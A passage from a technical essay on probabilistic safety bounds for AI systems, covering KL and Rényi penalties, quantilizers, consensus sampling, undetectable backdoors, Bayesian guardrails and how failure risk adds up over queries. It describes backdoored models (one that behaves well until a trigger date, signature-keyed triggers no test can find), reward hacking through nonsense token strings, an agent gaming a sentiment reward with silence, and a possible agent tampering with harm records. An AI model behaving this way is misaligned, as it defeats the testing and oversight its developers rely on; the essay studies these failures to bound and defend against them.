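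"Catastrophic" has a milder meaning in this theorem than in a safety case. It describes a policy that earns enormous reward but is no more useful than the base model, and the theorem does not imply that the policy's high-reward answers do harm. The same arithmetic would still apply if a developer relied on a KL limit to keep harmful answers rare.

Kwa and colleagues also give reasons for optimism. If the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of an answer's true quality, weakening the penalty keeps improving the answers. They tested two open reward models on random text and on text from a Llama chat model, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that one of the reward models would score too highly. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would incur 13.35 nats of KL divergence for only about 0.03 in extra reward. The policies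 in the theorem are only one family of high-scoring policies, so training may never find them, and a bounded reward rules them out. Still, errors are probably not independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why this kind of training has worked.

KL penalties also have theoretical support. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a very capable system with a fixed, imperfect objective causes a catastrophe unless that objective contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. With a suitable KL penalty towards a harmless base policy, however, even an objective with very little information can improve on that policy.

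This result is about average value, on a scale from −1 to 1. A one-in-a-thousand chance of the worst outcome lowers the average by at most 0.002, so a policy that carries this risk could easily count as an improvement. The result is reassuring only if the harm fits on the same scale as the benefits.

### Rényi penalties

A Rényi penalty punishes rare, extreme departures from the base model much more heavily than a KL penalty does. At order 2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that if the Rényi divergence from the base model is D, the average reward can rise by at most √(e^D − 1) times the standard deviation of rewards under the base model. With the 1/t³ tail above, that standard deviation is about 0.87, so limiting the Rényi divergence to 0.02 limits the rise to about 0.12. The same limit on the KL divergence puts no bound on the rise.

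*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound of this kind for every order above 1. It covers rewards whose tails fall at least as fast as e^(−(t/K)^θ), up to a constant, for some positive K and θ. These tails can be heavy when θ is below 1. Under the bound, the average reward can rise only by a finite amount that grows roughly as the limit on the divergence raised to the power 1/θ. The theorem does not cover power laws such as 1/t³, whose tails are too heavy.

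The two penalties also produce different policies. Under a KL limit, the best policy multiplies each answer's probability by an exponential function of its reward, so one answer with an extreme reward can dominate. Under a Rényi limit of order 2, the multiplier is zero for answers with rewards below some threshold and grows only linearly above it.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. They made the training rewards heavy-tailed by raising each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign, and they judged the results with a stronger reward model not used in training. Under the KL penalty, the stronger model's scores rose at first and then collapsed as the policy moved away from its starting point. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, they typically rose and levelled off. In a second experiment, the policy learned to attack a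 reward model with token strings that did not have to make sense. Rewards again rose while quality fell under the KL penalty, but not under Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4.

These experiments support the theory, but the judge was another reward model, not a person. The researchers also gave the penalty the same weight at every order. Because Rényi divergence never falls as the order rises, the higher orders penalized any given departure at least as heavily, so some of the benefit may have come from a stronger penalty. The researchers also did not measure how often the models gave catastrophic answers, which a safety case would need.

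### Quantilizers

Quantilizers limit the maximum divergence directly. Jessica Taylor proposed them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) for systems whose goals leave out something people care about. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution γ, which might give each action the probability that a human trader would take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the best ones until their total probability under γ reaches a chosen fraction q. It then draws an action at random from this top group, with probability proportional to γ.

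An action a in the top group has probability γ(a)/q, because the group's probabilities under γ add up to q and the quantilizer rescales them to add up to 1. Every other action has probability zero. No action or set of actions can therefore be more than 1/q times as likely as under γ, which gives the safety bound. If a human trader would cause a crash with probability 10⁻¹², a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would cause one with probability at most 10⁻¹⁰. The probability is that high only if every action that would cause a crash ranks in the top 1%. The expected value of any nonnegative cost function is also at most 1/q times its expected value under γ, so nobody has to list the possible harms in advance.

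Taylor also showed that no strategy with this guarantee achieves more expected utility than a quantilizer. If a strategy made some action more than 1/q times as likely as γ does, it would break the guarantee if that action were the only harmful one. Every action can therefore be at most 1/q times as likely as under γ. A quantilizer maximizes expected utility within this limit by giving the highest-ranked actions as much probability as the limit allows, until the probabilities sum to 1.

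Best-of-n sampling, a common method, has a similar guarantee. The developer draws n answers from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. If an answer has probability p in a single draw, the probability that it appears among n draws is at most np, so the method multiplies any risk by at most n.

### Consensus sampling

Quantilizers need one distribution that people trust. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, obtain a multiplicative bound from a group of k models when s of them are safe and nobody knows which. Their algorithm must be able to sample from every model and to calculate the probability that each one gives to any answer. It handles a prompt as follows:

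1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an answer y from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to y.
3. Accept y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
4. After a rejection, go back to the first step. After R rejections, give no answer.

Suppose there are three models and s is 2. An attacker has planted a backdoor in one model that makes it write a particular piece of malicious code half the time. The other two would write that code with probability 10⁻¹². One attempt draws the code with probability about 1/6. The average of the two smallest probabilities is 10⁻¹², so the algorithm accepts the code with probability 10⁻¹² divided by 1/6. Multiplying the probabilities of drawing and accepting the code gives a 10⁻¹² chance that the attempt outputs it, the same as without the backdoor.

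The proof uses the same cancellation. Let f(y) be the average of all k models' probabilities for an answer y, and let g(y) be the average of the s smallest. Each attempt draws y with probability f(y) and accepts it with probability g(y)/f(y), so it outputs y with probability g(y). By the union bound, up to R attempts output y with probability at most R × g(y). For each answer, g(y) is no more than the average probability from any fixed set of s models, including the s models with the lowest total risk. Summing over all unsafe answers shows that the algorithm's risk is at most R times the average risk of those s safest models. The argument works for any set of unsafe answers, so nobody has to define "unsafe" beforehand.

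The drawback is that the algorithm sometimes gives no answer. Each attempt succeeds with probability Z, the sum of g(y) over all answers, so all R attempts fail with probability (1 − Z)^R. Z depends on how much the models overlap. For two models, overlap is the sum, over all answers, of the smaller of their two probabilities. If two of three models are safe and overlap by 0.2, Z is at least 0.1. With 50 attempts, the user would then get no answer at most about 0.5% of the time, but the algorithm's risk could be up to 50 times the safe models' average risk.

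Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on an image generator, Janus-Pro-7B. Two sources produced ordinary images, and a third hid a fictitious credit card number in images that looked equally ordinary. Choosing a source at random would leak the number a third of the time. Consensus sampling leaked nothing on 30 prompts. It always returned an image with R = 4 but returned none for 37% of the prompts with R = 1. The researchers call this a sanity check because the corrupted source was easy to catch, since it gave its own images a probability of one and all others zero. Thirty prompts without a leak are also compatible with a leak rate of up to 12%.

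The main obstacle for language models is too little overlap, because a long answer can be worded in so many ways that two harmless models each give negligible probability to the other's text. The method works better for short or tightly specified answers, such as a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula. It also does little against jailbreaks that work on many models at once, because the s safest models are then unsafe too. The bound applies to one prompt at a time, so risk can accumulate over repeated use.

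*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticizes the algorithm for refusing too often and for its weakness against corrupted models that work together. These models can give safe answers very low probabilities so that the algorithm rejects those answers, and unsafe answers then make up a larger share of what remains. The bound of R times the average risk holds whatever the corrupted models do, but the attack can make the system much less useful.

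The proposed repair, Reliable Consensus Sampling, always gives an answer. It records every rejected candidate with its acceptance probability. If all R attempts fail, it keeps the candidates with the highest acceptance probabilities, up to s of them. For each one, it adds up the probabilities the models assign to it, leaving out the s smallest, and it returns the candidate with the highest total. In the paper's experiments, the new algorithm was safer and more useful than the original and took about as long.

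But the repair also changes the form of the guarantee. If μ is the average risk of the safe models and ρ is the probability that the fallback gives an unsafe answer, the new bound is

risk ≤ R × μ + (1 − Z)^R × ρ

The second term is additive. With μ = 10⁻¹², Z = 0.1 and R = 50, the first term is 5 × 10⁻¹¹ and the second can be as large as 0.005. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* treats the second term as negligible because it shrinks exponentially as R grows. That is reasonable when the models overlap well. At Z = 0.1, 263 attempts would bring the term below 10⁻¹², but if Z were one in a million, that would take about 28 million attempts. With only 50 attempts at that Z, the original algorithm would almost always return no output, and the repaired one would almost always use its fallback.

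### When the trusted system is not safe

A multiplicative bound keeps a risk small only if the risk is already small in the system the bound refers to. If a trader's habits would cause a crash once in a thousand decisions, a quantilizer based on them with q = 0.01 may cause one in ten. The copyright guarantee has the same weakness. Vyas and colleagues point out that if a user pastes a protected text into the prompt and asks for a copy, even the safe version will produce one, and the bound permits this. They consider this reasonable, since a word processor would do the same. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy the definition and still enable verbatim copying, for example through a prompt that contains only the ideas of a work and none of its wording.

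In practice the trusted policy is often a group of people, and the base policy is a model that imitates them. Cohen and colleagues show that a policy close to the imitator can still be far from the people. Suppose the people never take some action, while the imitator and the new policy both take it 1% of the time. The new policy's KL divergence from the imitator is then zero, but its KL divergence from the people is infinite.

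The problem is worst in unfamiliar situations. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives simpler ones more weight. For each hypothesis there is another that predicts the same behaviour until some unprecedented event and ruthless pursuit of reward afterwards. If the second hypothesis takes Δ more bits to write down, the imitator gives it at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. Data from before the event cannot change this ratio, because both hypotheses fit those data equally well. A reward-seeking system can therefore imitate people until the event and then pursue reward ruthlessly, while its total KL divergence from the imitator stays at most about Δ bits, no matter how much data the imitator learned from.

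A limit on the maximum divergence would not solve this. The imitator already assigns about 2^(−Δ) of its probability to the ruthless behaviour, so no sequence of ruthless actions is more than about 2^Δ times as likely under the new policy as under the imitator.

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real model, Mixtral. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a conversation, with a reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies and a total KL budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation. The agent learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a safe, neutral score. GPT-3.5, used as the judge, rated the original model's conversations better 89% of the time. Agents with a budget of 10 nats did much the same, though less consistently. Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 in probability, and the researchers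 doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence. Mixtral apparently makes this strange but simple behaviour far more likely than it is among people.

One proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns to it and uses the leftover probability to ask a human for help. With high probability, the imitator is then no more likely than the real people to take any given action, so a KL limit relative to the imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the people. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for a large language model.

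### Factors that multiply over many steps

Even with a safe reference, a small factor can become a large one if a system applies it at every step. Suppose a catastrophe requires twelve particular actions in a row, and a cautious person would take each with probability one in ten, so the whole sequence has probability 10⁻¹². A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can multiply each probability by up to ten. If all twelve actions rank in the top tenth, it will carry out the sequence with certainty while satisfying its bound at every step. Taylor warns that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

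This problem arises within a single answer from a language model, because the model writes one token at a time. If a method lets each token become at most 1.1 times as likely as under the base model, an answer of 500 tokens can become about 5 × 10²⁰ times as likely. KL divergence also adds up over tokens, and Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total rather than the figure per token. In their experiment, longer conversations contained at least as large a share of empty replies as shorter ones with the same limit on total KL divergence, even though that limit allowed less divergence per token.

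A developer can avoid the repeated multiplication by applying the limit to whole plans or answers. A quantilizer that ranked complete twelve-step plans with q = 0.1 would raise the risk in the example from 10⁻¹² to at most 10⁻¹¹. It would also be less capable, because it could only pick at random from the best tenth of the plans a person might have made.

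## What the probability is taken over

Suppose a developer claims that its assistant gives out a weapon design with probability at most one in a million. This claim is incomplete because it doesn't specify the random process that the probability describes. The same number can mean very different risks for different processes.

### Five sources of chance

In safety claims, the chance can come from any of the following:

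- The algorithm's own random choices. Designers of private algorithms add noise according to a known formula. Here one in a million means that one run in a million fails, whatever the input.
- The sampling of an answer. One in a million of the model's answers to a particular query might be harmful. This is the query's elicitation probability. Nobody designs it, so developers have to measure it.
- The draw of queries from a population. One in a million of the queries people send might lead to a harmful answer.
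- The training run. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, and one run in a million might produce a dangerous model. Developers normally release the result of a single run, so either every user gets the dangerous model or nobody does.
- An assessor's degree of belief. An expert might put the odds against a model being dangerous at a million to one. The model either is dangerous or isn't, and the odds describe only what the expert knows.

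In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) define a failure probability in which all the randomness comes from the input. They draw inputs from a specified distribution and always take the model's most likely next token, so the same input always gives the same output. In a talk on this work, *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) remarked that including random sampling would make little difference, since the random bits can be treated as part of the input. That is true of the average failure probability, but the distinction matters when a user chooses the input, because the user usually cannot choose the random bits.

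*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* emphasizes that the probability in differential privacy is taken only over the algorithm's noise, not over the data. The bound holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets, so even an attacker who could choose the dataset could not find one that breaks it.

Some researchers have proposed weaker definitions that do rely on randomness in the data. *Differential privacy with partial knowledge* (2019) considers a referendum in which an attacker knows 99% of the votes. The other 100,000 votes leave enough uncertainty to hide any one person's choice, even if officials publish the exact totals. This protection disappears if the attacker knows or controls all but one of the votes, as with the hospital's exact count of cancer patients. *The Pitfalls of Average-Case Differential Privacy* calls such assumptions tempting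 because statisticians routinely treat their data as drawn from a distribution.

Most AI failure rates are averages over queries, so they depend on the same kind of assumption. The assumption is riskier for a public chatbot than for a referendum, because anyone with an account can write whatever query they like.

### Two models with the same average

Suppose people choose their queries at random from a billion equally likely ones. Model A fails with probability 10⁻⁹ on every query, because of the way it samples its answers. Model B always fails on one query and never on the others. Both have an average failure rate of 10⁻⁹.

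| Use | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One random query | 10⁻⁹ chance of failure | 10⁻⁹ chance of failure |
| 2.5 billion random queries | 92% chance of at least one failure | 92% chance of at least one failure |
| One random query, sent 1,000 times | 10⁻⁶ chance of at least one failure | 10⁻⁹ chance that all 1,000 answers fail |
| Model B's bad query, sent once | 10⁻⁹ chance of failure | Certain failure |

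The two models behave identically on independent random queries, so testers who send such queries cannot tell them apart until they see a failure and repeat the query that caused it. If a user repeats one random query, the expected number of failures is still the same for both models, but Model B fails either every time or not at all.

An attacker who knows the bad query needs one attempt against Model B. Against Model A, any attacker needs about 690 million attempts for an even chance of success, and no choice of query improves the odds. The attacker can also post Model B's bad query online, so that people send it more often than once in a billion queries. But Model B is easier to repair, because a developer who finds the bad query can block it. Repair is seldom this simple in real models. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) points out that when a general pattern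 triggers the bad behaviour, an attacker can write a new trigger for every one the developer blocks.

The multiplicative bounds of the previous section can also apply to queries. If no query becomes more than r times as likely as it was in testing, the average failure rate can grow by at most a factor of r. With r = 1,000, a rate of 10⁻⁹ would rise to at most 10⁻⁶. But if that rate comes from a single query that always causes failure, an attacker who sends only that query makes it a billion times as likely, and the bound then allows a failure rate of 1.

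Cryptography has a real example of this contrast. Encryption software often has to check that a large number is prime, usually with the Miller–Rabin test, which examines the number using several smaller numbers called bases. Any composite (non-prime) number passes with a randomly chosen base at most a quarter of the time, so the chance that it passes with 15 random bases is below 10⁻⁹. This guarantee is like Model A's. If the software always uses the bases 2, 3, 5 and 7, the only composite number below 25 billion that passes is 3,215,031,751, but it passes every time.

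Fixed bases are therefore very reliable for random numbers but unsafe when an opponent supplies the number. Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues study this second situation in *Prime and Prejudice*. It can arise when a server supplies the parameters for secure messaging. Massimo and Paterson, two of these researchers, later designed a test with a guarantee that covers all inputs, and they describe it in *A Performant, Misuse-Resistant API for Primality Testing*.

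### A model that waits for a date

A model's queries can change even if nobody attacks it. Hilton describes a hypothetical model that checks every input for signs of the current year. It behaves exactly as its developers want until 2032, then does something completely different. Its failure rate on queries from 2026 is zero, and a billion clean tests would be accurate evidence of that. Those tests would provide no bound on its failure rate in 2032, because queries that convincingly come from 2032 have probability zero in 2026, so r is infinite.

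If testers try to fake the date by changing only the dates on some newspaper articles, a capable model may notice other details that don't fit and conclude that it is being tested. Hilton thinks methods that examine the model's internal workings are more promising, because they might find the part that checks the date, which developers could then remove.

He also suggests that testers could randomize the details they don't know, such as the name of the president in 2032, so that at least a tiny share of the inputs would convince the model. This would be easier than writing one convincing input. Wu and Hilton want this distribution of inputs to be wide enough to give some probability to every input the model could receive in use. They add that the definition of catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model could not satisfy it by accident on a strange input.

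Testers would then have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without necessarily finding an input that causes one. For example, they might find three neurons that each check a different detail, and see that the bad behaviour would follow if all three fired together. Available methods are still weak at this. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that estimates for the rarest events can collapse to zero, which here would wrongly indicate that there is no risk.

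### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Testers could at least guess what triggers the date-triggered model. A backdoor is a hidden change to a model that makes it misbehave on inputs with a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find.

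"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The model is accurate on the random sample of applications the bank checks. But the company can secretly sell applicants a service that changes a few insignificant digits of their application so that the model always approves it.

One way to build a backdoor into a model uses digital signatures, which are easy to check but infeasible to forge without a secret key. The altered model checks whether one part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, and changes its decision if it is. Someone who can only send queries has no feasible way to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. Further training may not remove this kind of backdoor.

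Another construction works against testers who can see everything, including the weights and the training data. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient algorithm can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one. A claim that training produces a dangerous model with probability at most p therefore assumes nobody has tampered with the random numbers. The client could supply them and demand a proof that the company used them, but Goldwasser and colleagues note that this is much harder if the company also provides the expertise.

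They proved the white-box result only for simple models with one hidden layer. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) observe that in one of those constructions, people without the key can find manipulated inputs at least as strong as the key holder's. The backdoors that Bogdanov and colleagues construct work in deep networks and give the key holder an exponentially large advantage. Even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish the altered network from an honest one. The networks must have a fixed random first layer that compresses the input, and later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and ordinary language models do not meet these conditions.

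These backdoors let the key holder take any input and find a very different one that the network treats as almost the same. Bogdanov and colleagues show that honestly trained networks of this type also contain such pairs, but nobody can find them efficiently. The honest and altered networks therefore have nearly the same failure rate on any fixed population of queries, but the key holder knows where the altered network fails.

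Some backdoors are easier to detect. Kaneko studied attackers who can influence training only through the labels on poisoned examples. If training can teach a model to recognize the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training to learn to recognize it. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters supported this. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, which an attacker can make hard to obtain.

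In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) ask whether a defender who inspects each input as it arrives can recognize the trigger. Defence is possible in some cases, but only because the trigger is chosen at random and the attacker has to use it. If attackers could choose their own trigger, hiding a backdoor would be too easy. Christiano and colleagues see backdoors as an analogy for models that behave well only during training, but they acknowledge that the analogy fails on this point. The date-triggered model's date is not chosen at random, so a guarantee over random triggers does not cover it.

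A developer may be able to make a backdoor harmless without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses ideas from random self-reducibility, a technique for answering one question by asking random ones. Suppose the correct answer f(x) is a linear function of x, in arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, and a model gets one input in a billion wrong. The user picks a random r, asks the model for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each input to the model is completely random on its own, so the result is wrong with probability at most two in a billion for every x, even if an attacker chose x.

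This turns a model like B into one like A, because the randomness now comes from the algorithm instead of the users. The method works only when the correct answer has a suitable mathematical structure, and a request for help with a weapon has no such answer. Adding random noise to the input is a more general defence, but the 2022 paper warns that it works only if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker will alter the input.

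### Confidence in a failure rate

Testers often report results such as "with 95% confidence, the failure rate is below 10⁻⁴". This statement contains two probabilities. The failure rate is a probability over the queries that users will send, and the confidence is a probability over the testers' random draw of queries.

Thirty thousand random queries without a failure would support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁴. If the true rate were 10⁻⁴, that many queries would produce no failures slightly less than 5% of the time, and a higher rate would make this even less likely. So if a model's true rate is 10⁻⁴ or more, a tester who requires 30,000 queries without a failure will approve it at most 5% of the time.

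The 5% is not the chance of a catastrophe. Even if the statement is true, a model with a failure rate just under 10⁻⁴ has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 10,000 queries. If the statement is false, the rate may be only slightly above 10⁻⁴. A model with a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ would pass the test only 0.25% of the time, and one with a rate of 10⁻³ would almost never pass.

The 5% is also not the probability that the statement is false for a particular model that passed. If a laboratory tests a thousand models that all have a failure rate just above 10⁻⁴, about 50 will pass, and the statement will be false for all 50. To say how likely a particular model is to be safe, an assessor also needs a prior belief about that model. The 5% also does not account for doubt about whether the testers drew the right kind of queries.

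Theorems about learning often have the same two layers. In one theorem, Kaneko proves that a defender with enough labelled examples will, with high probability, learn a rule that misclassifies at most a small share of inputs. If triggers are rarer than that share, a rule could miss every trigger and still satisfy the theorem. Kaneko's main argument avoids this problem by bounding the error separately for inputs with and without the trigger.

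### A bound that starts from belief

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) try to bound the risk of each action just before an AI system takes it. They compare the problem to a committee of wise people with different theories of the world. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. The most pessimistic member's estimate is always at least as high as the true risk, whereas an average of their predictions could hide a minority's correct warning.

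The proposed guardrail gives each theory a prior weight, its probability before any data, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as observations arrive. It ranks the theories by current weight and keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction c of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The guardrail blocks an action if any theory it keeps gives that action a probability of harm above a chosen limit.

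Let w be the prior weight of the true theory and κ the acceptable chance that the bound fails. If c is less than κ × w, then with probability at least 1 − κ,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory the guardrail keeps

at every moment and in every context. The proof relies on the fact that when the true theory generates the data, the expected value of 1/(its weight) never rises. The chance that its weight ever falls below κ × w is therefore at most κ. As long as the weight stays above that level, the guardrail keeps the true theory, because the weights of all the theories add up to only 1.

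In this bound, the probability κ is taken over the data that the true theory might have produced. None of the randomness comes from users' queries, so an attacker cannot break the bound by choosing an unusual context. But the bound depends on w, the assessor's degree of belief in the true theory. If w is zero, there is no guarantee, and nobody can check w without knowing which theory is true.

A small w also makes the guardrail very cautious. If w is one in a million and κ is 1%, c has to be below 10⁻⁸, so a theory with about a hundred-millionth of the total weight could block an action. Bengio and colleagues prove that a single cautious theory is eventually enough if the observations are independent draws from a fixed source. But they consider that assumption unrealistic, and their theorem doesn't specify how much data is needed.

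They tested the guardrail on a simulated game in which an agent chooses among ten actions up to 25 times. The reward for each action depends on which of 1,024 possible hidden patterns the game uses, and a reward above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the game. With c close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With c close to 1, it rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of c, it did about as well as a simpler guardrail that averages the theories' predictions, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

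Outside a small game, nobody can calculate the weights exactly, and Bengio and colleagues list the effect of approximation errors as an open problem. An agent might learn to exploit these errors. The system also needs a definition of harm and reliable records of when harm occurs. As long as the records are accurate, no data can distinguish a theory about real harm from a theory about recorded harm. With a small enough c, the guardrail will very probably keep both theories. If tampering with the records is harmful under the theory about real harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

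The limit applies to each action separately, so the risk can add up over many actions even when the guardrail uses the true theory. In the simulated game, such a guardrail prevented nearly all explosions when the limit was low, but not when it was 10%. An agent that took 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of an explosion, would set off at least one 93% of the time.

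## Adding up risk over many queries

The chance of a catastrophic answer adds up over the queries an assistant receives, just as the chance of an explosion added up over the agent's 25 actions.

If n independent queries each fail with probability p, all of them pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

Pr[at least one failure] = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The union bound gives a simpler limit that does not need independence:

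Pr[at least one failure] ≤ n × p

The chance that at least one of two queries fails is the sum of their separate chances of failing minus the chance that both fail, so it cannot exceed the sum. Adding queries one at a time extends this bound to any n. If the queries have different failure probabilities, the bound is the sum of those probabilities instead of n × p.

The two results nearly agree when n × p is small. At n × p = 0.01, the formula gives 0.995% and the union bound gives 1%. Once n × p reaches 1, the union bound is no longer informative. If failures tend to occur together, as they may across copies of one model, the chance of at least one failure is lower than the formula gives, but a failure is more likely to come with others.

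The table gives the chance of at least one failure among n independent queries.

| p | n = 10⁶ | n = 10⁸ | n = 10¹⁰ | n = 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 63% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 1% | 63% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.01% | 1% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.000001% | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% |

ChatGPT received 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, or about 9 × 10¹¹ a year, so the last column is roughly a year's use of a large chatbot. Keeping the chance of any failure over that year to 1% requires a p of about 10⁻¹⁴.

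*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) forecasts incidents from test results by calculating the expected number of failures, n × p. A model that fails ten times as often in testing therefore gets a forecast ten times as high. The forecast also depends on what counts as a failure, so the paper recalculates p under several definitions, using 9,000 answers per model to the same 90 prompts.

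### How privacy losses add up

Privacy researchers use the term composition for how risk adds up over many queries. Suppose an analyst asks 10,000 questions about the same hospital records, and each answer satisfies a pure guarantee with ε = 0.01. The probability of a list of independent answers is the product of their separate probabilities. Changing one person's record can multiply each of these by at most e^0.01, so it can multiply the product by at most e^100. In general, k uses of an algorithm with a pure guarantee of ε satisfy a pure guarantee of kε, a result called basic composition. For approximate guarantees, the δ terms also add up, to kδ.

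A total ε of 100 is useless because it allows a factor of more than 10⁴³. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) shows that no better pure guarantee is possible in general, because some lists of answers reach the limit. But these lists are extremely rare. With Laplace noise, they occur only when the noise pushes all k answers in the same direction, which happens with probability 2^(−k).

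In 2010, Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan proved that the total is much smaller if the guarantee may ignore such rare lists. This result is called advanced composition. Dwork (2022), in *Differential privacy*, states it as follows. For any extra allowance δ′ above zero, k uses of an algorithm with parameters ε and δ satisfy an approximate guarantee with

total ε = ε × √(2k × ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

total δ = kδ + δ′

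With k = 10,000, ε = 0.01 and δ′ = 10⁻⁶, the first term is about 5.3 and the second about 1.0, so the total ε is about 6.3 instead of 100. Later proofs halved the second term, which reduces the total to about 5.8, and *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) gives the exact best bound. The total grows roughly with the square root of the number of uses as long as the first term dominates.

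The total grows this slowly because privacy losses can be positive or negative, so they partly cancel. Randomized response with ε = 0.01 gives the true answer 50.25% of the time, with a loss of 0.01, and the false answer 49.75% of the time, with a loss of −0.01. Over 10,000 independent uses, the analyst can expect about 5,025 true answers and 4,975 false ones. The losses add up to about 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1. The probability of a total above 5.8 is well below one in a million. The total would reach 100 only if every answer were true, which has a probability with nearly 3,000 zeros after the decimal point.

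### Why catastrophic risk behaves like δ

Advanced composition does not slow the growth of the δ terms. Steinke describes the worst algorithm that an approximate guarantee permits, which has an infinite privacy loss with probability δ on each use. The probability of at least one infinite loss in k uses is 1 − (1 − δ)^k, which is the failure formula with δ in place of p and k in place of n. Later answers cannot offset an infinite loss, because an attacker who is certain of a fact stays certain even when a noisy answer points the other way.

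An assistant's catastrophic failures do not cancel either. Some ordinary errors average out, such as cost estimates that are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but a million good answers do not undo one working weapon design. The probability of catastrophic failure therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of queries, like δ, rather than with its square root, like ε. A developer who assumed square-root growth would understate the risk over a trillion queries by a factor of a million.

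Privacy engineers can tolerate δ terms that add up because they can make each one tiny with little sacrifice. Dwork describes the usual method, which is to allow each of T uses δ/T so that the total stays at δ. Dividing a 1% limit over a trillion queries in the same way gives a p of 10⁻¹⁴. Developers of language models have no comparable setting that makes p a trillion times smaller with only a modest sacrifice.

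### Filters and odometers

People usually choose their next question after seeing the last answer. In Steinke's example, an employer asks how many employees are being treated for cancer before and after hiring someone. The employer can then subtract the first count from the second to find out whether the new employee is being treated, as with the hospital's exact count.

The composition theorems above still hold if an analyst chooses each question based on earlier answers. But as Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, the theorems also require the number of uses, and the ε and δ of each use, to be fixed in advance, which people generally overlook. An analyst who keeps asking until some answer exceeds a threshold might go on indefinitely, so no useful ε can describe the process before it starts.

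Rogers and colleagues defined two tools for this situation. A privacy filter starts with a total budget and cuts off access before the privacy loss exceeds it. A privacy odometer has no budget but gives an upper limit on the loss so far after every use. With high probability, all of these limits are correct.

Adding up the ε and δ of each use gives a valid filter and a valid odometer. Putting the same numbers into the advanced composition formula can give a lower reading, but that reading may be wrong. The total loss rises and falls because individual losses can be positive or negative, and the formula limits the total only at a point fixed beforehand. An odometer must also be right if the analyst stops when the total is unusually high. Rogers and colleagues prove that odometers sometimes need a slightly looser limit for this reason, while filters can match advanced composition up to a constant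 factor.

*Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues, 2022) removed the constant factor for filters. Its filter keeps running totals of ε² and δ, and stops when the next use would push either total over its limit. A budget of about 5.8, with an extra δ of 10⁻⁶, allows 10,000 uses at ε = 0.01 or 2,500 uses at ε = 0.02. The analyst can also mix the two, deciding along the way. The separate total for δ lets the filter handle algorithms that occasionally have an infinite loss.

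The filter works only if each use satisfies its stated ε and δ whatever the earlier outputs were. A claim about an AI system can meet a similar condition if the next query fails with probability at most p after any possible history. The probability of at least one failure in n queries is then at most 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, even when the queries depend on one another. If p is only an average over typical queries, this limit does not hold against an attacker who learns something from every refusal.

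### A risk budget for an AI system

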